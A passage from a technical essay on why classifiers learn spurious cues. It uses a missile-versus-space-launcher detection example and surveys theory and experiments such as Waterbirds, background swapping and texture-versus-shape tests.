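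Better measurements could help without any new launches. Suppose the classifier gets a second motion cue, also 85% accurate and independent of the other two cues. When the two motion cues agree, their combined weight of 3.47 is enough to outweigh place. Average accuracy rises to 96.5%, and accuracy on unusual launches rises from zero to 72%, the chance that both motion cues are right. Independent cues are hard to find, though. López García's simulated system calculated speed and acceleration from the same estimated positions, so an error in the positions would affect both.

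### What depends on the invented numbers

The example shows that the wrong rule can be the best one for the training data. This can happen without a bug, a shortage of computing power or a mislabelled launch, and a better optimiser would only find the place rule more reliably. The example can't show how often this happens in real systems, because the result depends on the chosen figures of 95% for place and 85% for motion. If the figures were swapped, the best rule would follow motion. The example also doesn't cover cases where the intended cue is perfect but training still produces a classifier that relies on the spurious one.

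A published experiment has almost the same structure. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained a neural network to sort handwritten digits into low and high. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. If the two training sets count equally, colour is right 85% of the time in training, so the log-odds rule follows colour and would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. The network scored 87.4% and 17.1%. A network that saw the digits without colour scored about 73% on both. The arithmetic came close to predicting the trained network's scores, at least in an experiment built around two cues.

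Nobody can tell from the numbers alone that place is the spurious cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured digits to an abstract problem with two binary cues, then runs a version in which colour is the stable cue and shape the unstable one, which changes only the names in the abstract problem. Place is the spurious cue only because its link to the label is likely to break, and we judge that likely because we know people can move a missile more easily than they can change how it flies.

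Developers can get a hint about which cue is more dependable if they keep their data sources separate. Suppose the archive combines two collections of equal size, and place agrees with the label in 99% of one and 91% of the other, while motion agrees in 85% of both. The variation in place suggests it is the less dependable cue, even though it is more accurate than motion in each collection. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling all the examples together, a common practice, destroys this evidence.

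For real rockets, the most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. The Space Review describes the Dnepr, a Russian space launcher converted from an intercontinental missile, which has flown from an operational missile base. Its launch site suggests a missile, and its motion may well too. If all 25 launchers from unusual places were converted missiles that accelerated like the originals, the motion rule would get every one wrong, and equal weighting would not recover the 85%.

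The labels may be less certain than the example assumes. In July 2006 North Korea launched a Taepodong 2 that failed about 40 seconds into flight. The Space Review found no consensus on whether it was a missile test or an attempted satellite launch, even though the United States, South Korea and Japan had all been watching. An archive has to label that launch as one or the other, or leave it out.

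### A perfect missile detector and the question of attack

Now suppose better sensors make the motion cue right every time. The classifier relies on motion and scores 100% in all four groups. The data gap no longer matters, but the crew still needs to know whether a launch is an attack.

The classifier cannot learn from the invented archive whether a launch is an attack, because all 500 missiles flew in tests and no launch is labeled "attack". If it were trained on the label "missile" and its output were read as "attack", every missile test would cause a false alarm. Labeling each archived launch by whether it was an attack would not help either, because all 1,000 labels would be "no".

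A missile accelerates in much the same way in a test as in an attack, so even perfect missile detection doesn't change the probability that a given missile launch is an attack. If one missile launch in 100 is an attack, a launch correctly classified as a missile has a 1% chance of being one. If 60 in 100 are attacks, as might happen in a war, the chance is 60%. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from information outside it.

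More unusual launches would not help a classifier recognize attacks. Adding 900 test flights from unusual places would make the four groups equal in size and remove the original classifier's reliance on place, but none of the added launches would be attacks. Attack labels would not remove the reliance on place. If the archive's missiles had included some from a war, and a historian had marked which ones were attacks, a classifier could start to learn the difference. But the one trained to separate missiles from launchers would still get the 50 unusual launches wrong. The two gaps need different remedies because closing one does not help close the other.

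The remedies can even conflict. Equal weighting teaches the classifier to ignore place, including the direction of flight. Although direction is a spurious cue to what the rocket is, the system still needs it to judge what the rocket is for, since a missile heading for a foreign city is more worrying than one heading for an empty stretch of ocean.

Past conventional missile attacks do provide examples to learn from. López García notes that Germany fired about 3,000 V-2 rockets in the Second World War, mostly at London and Antwerp. But Scharre's objection concerns nuclear attack, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says there is "zero actual data" even on what would reliably indicate that a pre-emptive strike was imminent.

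Other kinds of information can narrow the gap. Saltini and colleagues describe decision-support systems that, after the first warning, combine data from several sensors with intelligence reports and live communications. These sources are ambiguous too. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears a strike. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of forces so that its leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted the leaders' existing beliefs, and the program's assessments then reinforced those beliefs.

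When developers can't obtain the missing label, they can at least limit the output to what the sensors measured. In 1983, the Soviet warning system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although its satellites had measured a flash. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that a display reading "flash" would have carried less risk of misplaced trust, though the officer would have had to interpret it himself.

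## Theory: why training can favour the wrong cue

In the launch example, the best rule followed place because motion was wrong 15% of the time. If motion were always right, the log-odds formula would give it an infinite weight and the best classifier would ignore place. Many real tasks do have a cue that is always right. Whether a photograph should be labelled "cow", for example, depends only on the animal in it, yet networks trained on such photographs often rely on the background. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, which differ mainly in what they assume about the cues.

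### Simplicity bias

Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which measures the loss on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Simplicity bias* is SGD's tendency to produce simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that cue alone. Acceleration, for example, would need one cut-off if every missile accelerated faster than every launcher, but two if the launchers fell in a middle band with missiles on both sides.

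Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units and $d$ inputs. One input separates the classes with a single cut-off, another does so with two, and the rest are noise. Both cues are perfectly reliable. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights from the simple cue ($w_1$) and the banded cue ($w_2$) to any hidden unit satisfy, with high probability,

$$|w_1|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad |w_2|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

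The banded cue's weight is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ and has barely moved from its random starting value. The first training step, which changes each weight in proportion to the average of label times cue, shows roughly why. With labels of +1 and −1, the simple cue contributes +1 for every example. The banded cue is 0 for one class and equally often +1 and −1 for the other, so its contributions cancel.

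In experiments, the bias towards simple cues persisted even when the simple cue was less reliable than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple cue that could predict 95% of labels and many cues that each predicted every label but needed six cut-offs. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data, and scrambling the simple cue reduced that to 50%. With the simple cue removed, the same networks reached 100%. The shortcut raised the held-out score in the worked example, but here it lowered the score, so a developer who knew that 100% was attainable could have noticed that something was wrong.

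Demonstrations like this depend on datasets whose cues the researchers built themselves. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. But simplicity does not explain why a network would rely on a spurious cue when the intended one is just as simple.

### Geometric and statistical skew

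Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks that ought to be easy. The intended features predict the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use them, and the spurious cue takes only two values. Their analysis relies on the *margin*, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the classifier's output. It is positive when the answer is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy) slowly approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

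$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Suppose the motion cue always equals the label, and the place cue equals the label except in unusual launches, where it has the opposite sign. The usual launches require $w_m+w_p\ge 1$ and the unusual ones require $w_m-w_p\ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_m=1$ and $w_p=0$, so a single exception in the archive makes this classifier ignore place.

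Real inputs are messier than one tidy number. When Nagarajan and colleagues separated images of digits by shape alone, the weights they needed grew with the number of images. It follows that separating a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than separating the whole dataset. The cheapest classifier therefore uses the spurious cue for the majority and small shape weights for the exceptions. The researchers call this a *geometric skew*. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for everything. With a spurious cue of ±1, its weight satisfies

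$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1$$

At $r=0.01$ the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the cue lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less, which makes the answer wrong. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight to zero. The theorem is less informative between these extremes, and at $r=0.25$ it allows any weight from 0 to 3. It also takes the growth of the weights as an observed fact. The reason may be that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but the paper doesn't prove this.

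A *statistical skew* can occur even in the tidy case with two numbers, because nobody trains for an infinite time. Let $p$ be the share of launches where place agrees with the label. With a loss of $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the logarithmic loss here, the average is

$$L=e^{-w_m}\left[p\,e^{-w_p}+(1-p)\,e^{w_p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_p$ to zero gives $w_p=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p=0.95$ that is 1.47, half the weight place received in the worked example. The motion weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the number of training steps $t$, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Place's influence relative to motion therefore fades in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring $t$. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that it fades at this rate in all their easy tasks without a geometric skew.

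An experiment to isolate the effect in neural networks used two copies of every image, one with the spurious cue matching the label and one with it reversed. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry unchanged, but the networks trained on the lopsided set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue's strength and its link to the label. The theorems also show that linear models in these tasks avoid the failure when neither skew is present.

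### Large margins and memorised exceptions

A classifier can also fit the exceptions to a shortcut by memorising them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on an intended cue that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but had ten times the numerical scale, and 298 columns of random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified all the training data correctly. It scored under 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

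An invented example shows why the max-margin rule allows this. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise values per record, each with variance 1. A model that uses only the intended cue needs a weight of 1, which has a squared size of 1. The shortcut has a larger scale, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the other records, with a squared size of only 0.01. This leaves the 10 exceptions with a margin of −1, and each needs another 2. The model can make up the difference by adding 0.002 times each exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to its weights. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 1,000, so the exception's margin rises by 2. Other records' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, so their margins hardly change. The added weights have a squared size of about $10\times0.002^2\times1{,}000=0.04$, which brings the total to about 0.05, compared with 1 for the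 intended cue.

The total is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the correct rule. Correcting for the small disturbances to other records would raise it, but it would stay far below 1. A new exception has different noise, so the memorised part doesn't help, and the classifier follows the shortcut to the wrong answer. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the intended cue if exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut has a large enough scale. Accuracy on new exceptions is then 50% at best. The shortcut could have a large scale just because of the units used. For example, a launch record might store longitude in degrees and acceleration in multiples of gravity, which would give longitude much larger values unless the developers standardise the inputs.

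In this account, training favours the wrong cue because it rewards ever larger margins. A classifier that gave every training example the same margin would have to use the intended cue alone, if it had fewer inputs than examples. Puli and colleagues therefore tried losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, where gender is the spurious cue, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, averaged over two runs. The gain supports the explanation, but much of the error remained.

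Memorisation also helps explain why enlarging a model can lower its worst-group accuracy while its average accuracy improves, as Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020. A larger model has more ways to memorise the exceptions, so it can keep the shortcut and still fit all the training data. But a model doesn't have to be large to favour the shortcut, since the one that Puli and colleagues trained had fewer parameters than examples.

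Counting each unusual launch 19 times, as in the worked example, helps only if the model cannot fit every launch. If it can, the max-margin conditions apply equally to every example, however many times it is counted, so the repeated counting does not change the solution that training approaches. Discarding usual launches until the groups are equal does change the solution, but it leaves the developer with 100 training launches instead of 1,000, and Puli and colleagues warn that smaller samples make overfitting more likely.

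### Gradient starvation and available cues

A network can also fail to learn one cue because another lowers the loss so quickly that little error remains to learn from. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this *gradient starvation*. With logarithmic loss, an example with margin $m$ affects the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 once the margin reaches 5. If the network uses place to reach that margin early on the usual launches, which make up 95% of the archive, it almost stops learning about motion from them.

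*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned this into a theorem. Let $z_j$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$ and $s_i$ the strength of feature $i$ in the data. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

so making one feature stronger reduces what the network ends up learning about the other. The theorem shows that the stronger of two features starves the weaker if their learning is coupled. Its proof covers only a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. A "feature" in it is also a mathematical direction in the data, which need not match anything a person would name. The proposed remedy is to penalise the square of the network's outputs, and this is one of the losses that Puli and colleagues tested. They found that it also works in their linear example, where an assumption behind the starvation result fails, and they credit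 the equal margins instead. The remedy's success therefore doesn't establish which explanation is right.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Its theory and experiments indicate that a network can rely on a more available cue over a more predictive one. It also finds that shortcut bias is inevitable in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not in a linear model. Puli and colleagues did get a shortcut from a linear model, but only by giving the cue a larger scale and giving the model noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

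The two properties are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Measured availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned after another one, so a developer could not use it to rule shortcuts out.

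### The choice of optimiser

Since 2025, theorists have paid more attention to how the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects which cues a classifier learns. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The simplest version uses only the gradient's sign, so the weight on a faint cue moves as fast as the weight on a strong one. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses data with two informative inputs, in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. It proves that plain gradient descent produces a straight boundary that uses one input, while the sign-only version of Adam produces a bent boundary that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss.

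In their experiments, too, Adam relied less on the spurious cue than SGD did. When the cue was a coloured patch on images of digits, accuracy after they swapped the colours was 66.6% for SGD and 86% for Adam. In a harder test, each image had a digit above a vehicle, and the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the networks had already learned much of the information about the vehicles but had not been using it. In the toy example in *Gradient Starvation*, however, switching to Adam did not change the boundary.

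Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have used for large language models, makes all the independent directions of an update the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare it with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified Muon learns all the components at the same speed, and each takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so it finishes the weakest first.

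Simplicity bias helps when the intended cue is the dominant one, although earlier papers had claimed that equal learning protects against shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on images of digits in which a single pixel also gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon on images without it, because SGD learned the digit first. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon began to do better, because SGD now learned the pixel first.

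Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, found a similar dependence on the task. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single strong cue agreed with it about 90% of the time in training. Muon was right in only 24.7% of cases where the cue and the label conflicted, compared with 35.7% for SGD with momentum and 38.3% for Adam. In another task, where the label depended on pairs of signals, Muon had the highest accuracy in such cases, at 83.4%. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the cue in the second agreed with the label only about 65% of the time in training, but the results still show that an optimiser's resistance to shortcuts isn't fixed.

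Zhang and Liu also tested how irrelevant inputs interfere with learning. On the hardest half of one task, all 20 optimiser configurations scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When they froze the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs throughout training, accuracy for the three main optimisers rose to around 70%. Hiding those inputs after ordinary training did not help. The task contained no spurious cue, so the result supports the account of memorised exceptions only indirectly, but it shows that fitting noise can keep a network from learning the real rule.

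### What one source of data cannot settle

The optimiser can make this much difference because the data often leave the choice open. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equivalent held-out performance. If $R(f)$ is the expected loss of predictor $f$ on the training source, the candidates are

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon=\{f: R(f)\le \min_{f'}R(f')+\varepsilon\}$$

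for some small $\varepsilon$. The random seed or the optimiser determines which member the developer gets, and held-out accuracy cannot rank them because they all score about the same. They may still disagree after a shift, as the systems that D'Amour and colleagues retrained did. The worked example was not underspecified in this sense, because place beat motion by ten points. It would be if both cues were perfect in the archive.

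A short argument shows that no cleverer algorithm can fix this. Imagine two worlds whose archives are identical, with place and motion both matching the label in every launch. After training, motion stays reliable in world A and place reverses. In world B, place stays reliable and motion reverses. A learning algorithm sees the same archive in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier. On new launches where the cues conflict, suppose the classifier follows motion in a share $q$ of cases. Its accuracy on those launches is

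$$\text{Acc}_A+\text{Acc}_B=q+(1-q)=1$$

It can't exceed 50% in both worlds. A larger archive doesn't help, because it is also the same in both, and a randomised algorithm only changes the average value of $q$. The argument is closely related to the "no free lunch" theorem. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites that theorem as the reason every learning algorithm needs assumptions.

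A developer usually knows which of the two worlds is real, though the argument treats both as possible. Missiles are easier to move than to redesign, which rules out world B, and the developer can build that knowledge into the choice of inputs or the loss. A convolutional network already has such an assumption about position built in. So the argument proves that a developer needs some outside knowledge, which is sometimes easy to get.

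A single source can be enough to tell the intended cue from the spurious one if the intended cue is never wrong and the archive contains at least one exception to the spurious cue. Puli and colleagues use this to choose models without group labels, because only a model that relies more on the perfect cue can reach the highest validation accuracy. But the assumption that the intended cue is perfect can fail. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour was the more reliable cue, so anyone who assumed that the more reliable cue was the intended one would have wrongly chosen colour.

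### Whether the data or the learner is at fault

These results support two explanations for why a classifier relies on a spurious cue. The first is a fault in the data: the cue adds information that the other inputs lack, so any learner that minimises average loss will use it. New examples should then help, while changing the optimiser should make little difference. The second is a fault in the learner, which relies on the cue even though the data already contain what it needs. In that case, a different optimiser or loss should reduce the reliance without new examples.

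Removing the spurious cue and retraining can help to show whether the problem lies in the data or the learner. In the coloured-digit experiment, removing colour lowered accuracy in the training environments, so colour had been supplying information and the problem was in the data. When Shah and colleagues removed their simple cue, accuracy rose from 95% to 100%, so the problem was in the learner. For the launch classifier with an 85% motion cue, the problem is in the data, because motion is not the best predictor in that archive, whatever the optimiser. If the motion cue were perfect and the spurious cue had a few exceptions, the problem would be in the learner. If the spurious cue had no exceptions, both cues would fit the data equally well, and the classifier's choice would depend on the learner's bias. The test is harder to apply to real launch records, where the apparent motion may itself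 reveal the site.

Neither diagnosis means that balanced data are always safe. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simplicity can harm one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the network than others. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy dropped by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. They traced the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

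In my reading of the evidence as a whole there is no need to pick one diagnosis for every case.

### From small models to large networks

The proofs concern linear models, networks with one or two layers, or networks so wide that their internal features hardly change during training. They show that a mechanism is enough to produce a shortcut under stated conditions, but not how often it operates in large networks. Those networks may start from features learned on other data, and several mechanisms may act on them at once. Nagarajan and colleagues expect many further kinds of failure in deep networks and leave open whether a single remedy could fix them all.

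Experiments on larger networks agree with the theory mostly on the direction of effects. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the curves from their linear theory resembled how a convolutional network learned the digit and the pixel over time, and they offer the theory as a mental model. The theory did not predict the brightness at which Muon would overtake SGD.

The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, which limits their use in practice. The result from Puli and colleagues requires the number of inputs to be at least $C\,k\ln(3n)$, where $k$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ the number of examples and $C$ an unknown constant. For the invented archive, with 50 exceptions among 1,000 launches, the minimum is about $400\,C$. If $C$ is near 1, a classifier that receives a few dozen measurements per track falls outside the theorem, and one that receives raw images with thousands of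 pixels may fall inside it. The shortcut may still win in a classifier outside the theorem, because the theorem only gives conditions under which the shortcut must win.

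## Controlled experiments: planting a cue and watching the model use it

Theory explains why a network may rely on the wrong cue, but it rarely predicts how strongly. Researchers measure this by planting a cue in the training data. They make the cue agree with the label in a chosen share of examples, train a network as usual, and test it on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. The more accuracy falls, the more the network relied on the cue.

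A simple model helps in reading the fall. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers goes by the cue in a share $c$ of cases and by the intended property, with accuracy $a$, in the rest. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{matched}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{mismatched}}=\big[c+(1-c)\,a\big]-(1-c)\,a=c$$

A fall of 20 points would mean that the cue decides one case in five. Real networks combine cues within each example instead of switching between them, so $c$ is only a convenient summary.

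A developer could use a flight simulator to run such an experiment on launches. The training flights would have the same mix of sites as the worked example, but in the test every missile would fly from a spaceport and every space launcher from a missile range. Most published experiments use photographs, where planting a cue takes little more than cutting and pasting.

### Birds on the wrong background

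The best-known planted cue is in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made from two existing collections. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group:

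| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Half of the test birds have the wrong background, which makes the measured accuracy on those birds much more precise. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, it would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% in that group would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The actual test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which reduces the margin to about 4 points.

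Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, that had been pretrained on other photographs. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is much higher because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training set, where mismatched birds make up only 5%. A random held-out test would have weighted the groups the same way.

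Stopping training early made the network's reliance on the background much clearer. After a single pass through the training data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network first learned something close to a pure background rule and dealt with the exceptions later. By the end of training it classified every exception in the training set correctly, but not every new one, so it had probably memorised some of the training exceptions, as the theory of large margins would predict. Between the first pass and the end of training, worst-group accuracy rose by 53 points and the average by 3.5, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the larger change.

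Results on Waterbirds also vary with the details of training. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained the same type of network in the ordinary way and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, averaged over five runs. One likely reason for the difference is that they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a validation set. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half the birds in each class have the wrong background, so choosing when to stop by accuracy on that set favours networks that rely less on the background. Few developers would have such a set unless they already suspected that models might rely on the cue.

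Roder and Schweighofer then removed the 240 mismatched birds, which made up only 5% of the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 33.4%, and accuracy over the whole test set, with every picture counted equally, dropped from 93.6% to 68.4%. If the network got every matched bird right, it got about 37% of the mismatched ones right, which would put $c$ at 63%. An archive of launches with no missiles from unusual places would resemble this reduced training set.

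### Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary photographs

Waterbirds has two classes and four kinds of scenery that are easy to tell apart. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on photographs' original backgrounds. They grouped some pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They kept the natural correlations between objects and backgrounds in the training pictures and changed the backgrounds at test.

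Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified 40–50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain information about the object's class. To test whether a normally trained network uses that information, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another picture.

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which could lower accuracy by themselves. The researchers therefore made one test set with new backgrounds from the same class and another with backgrounds from a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Editing the pictures therefore lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and randomizing the background's class lowered it by another 14.3. Without the same-class set,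 the researchers would have attributed the whole 20.7-point drop to misleading backgrounds. Across the network designs they trained in this way, the drop from randomizing the background's class ranged from about 13 to 22 points.

A network classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly when they were intact but incorrectly after a random background swap, though the editing itself must account for some of these errors. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. This is a worst-case figure, because one such background was enough for an object to count, but some backgrounds misled the network on many objects. The most effective insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

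The researchers varied the training set from a quarter of its basic size to four times that size. Accuracy rose with more data on every test set, but the gap between same-class and random backgrounds hardly changed. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones, which might have made the network rely more on the animal, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. A network trained on randomly swapped backgrounds scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, close to guessing. The correlation between background and class in the training pictures was therefore the main cause of the network's reliance on backgrounds.

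The experiment also contained a small accidental cue. Removing an object leaves a hole, or a visible patch where the hole was filled in, and the size of either is a clue to what the object was. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, twice the rate of guessing. Anyone who plants or removes a cue has to check for side effects like this one.

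### Choosing among cues that all work

In natural photographs, a network might use the background because it adds information that the object alone does not provide. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ruled that out in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by making several cues equally predictive. Their pictures show simple figures on a black background, sorted into three classes. In the training set, each class has its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could use any one of the four to classify every picture correctly. The test pictures mix the cues, for example by giving a figure the colour of one class and the shape of another, and the network's answer shows which cue it used.

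The models relied on colour nearly every time. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer (a newer design that divides a picture into patches and compares them) classified the mixed pictures almost perfectly by colour. When scored on any other cue, they got about 33%, which is what a pure colour rule would get. A small ResNet relied less heavily on colour and also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking stayed the same across ten runs of each experiment from different random starting values.

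The random seed mattered in the systems that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, but it made little difference here because colour was so much easier to learn than the other cues. A network needed about 1,200 adjustable parameters to memorise the classes by colour, 4,600 by size, 17,600 by shape and more than 273,000 by orientation. This order agrees with the theory of simplicity bias. When Scimeca and colleagues dropped colour from the set of matching cues, the networks used size rather than shape. Removing one shortcut may therefore only lead a network to use another.

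On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This effect was weaker than the one for colour, but it means the easiest cue for a network to learn can be one its developers have a duty to keep out of the decision.

Which launch cue is easier to learn would depend on how the developers present the data. If they give the classifier only positions over time, the launch site may well be easier, because it is a fixed pair of coordinates, while acceleration has to be worked out from several positions. If they supplied acceleration directly, it might be just as easy to learn.

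### Reading the scene instead of the movement

Still pictures are an imperfect guide to launch detection because a launch is partly a movement. Action recognition, in which a program names what people in a video are doing, is a closer comparison. A program that has learned to associate swimming pools with "swimming" can do well on ordinary clips without analysing motion.

In *Mimetics* (2021), which Scimeca and colleagues cite as an example of shortcuts, Weinzaepfel and Rogez tested for this problem with clips of people miming. A mime swims without water or bowls without a ball, so the clips show the movement without the usual setting and objects. People can generally tell what a mime is doing, but video networks that recognised the same actions in ordinary clips did poorly on the mimes. Because the test removes the scene and the objects together, and mimes tend to exaggerate, the poor results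 cannot be attributed to the missing scene alone.

A simulated launch experiment could separate these causes better, because the experimenter could start the same flight from any site. They would have to recalculate the satellite's view of the flight for each site.

### Texture against shape

Networks can also rely on unintended cues in the object itself, though researchers disagree about what the experiments on this measured. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks (CNNs) mostly classified them by texture. This result became the standard account of how people and CNNs differ.

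Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the test's design in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. The texture also carried colours and bits of outline from the second object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

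Burgert and colleagues also think that a forced choice between two cues asks the wrong question. A network may prefer the more conspicuous cue in a conflict without depending on it in normal pictures. Their own test suppresses one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy survives. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them, using 9 large tiles for overall shape or 36 small ones for local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, and this time the people chose from written names. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

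| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(CLIP is a model that learned from pictures paired with captions. The version here is a vision transformer.)

Shuffling small tiles leaves texture almost intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Texture alone was therefore not enough for it, unless the new edges between tiles caused the loss. The evidence that texture matters little is weaker, because the experiment suppressed shape more strongly than texture. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Most of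 the test pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may have favoured pictures with several redundant cues.

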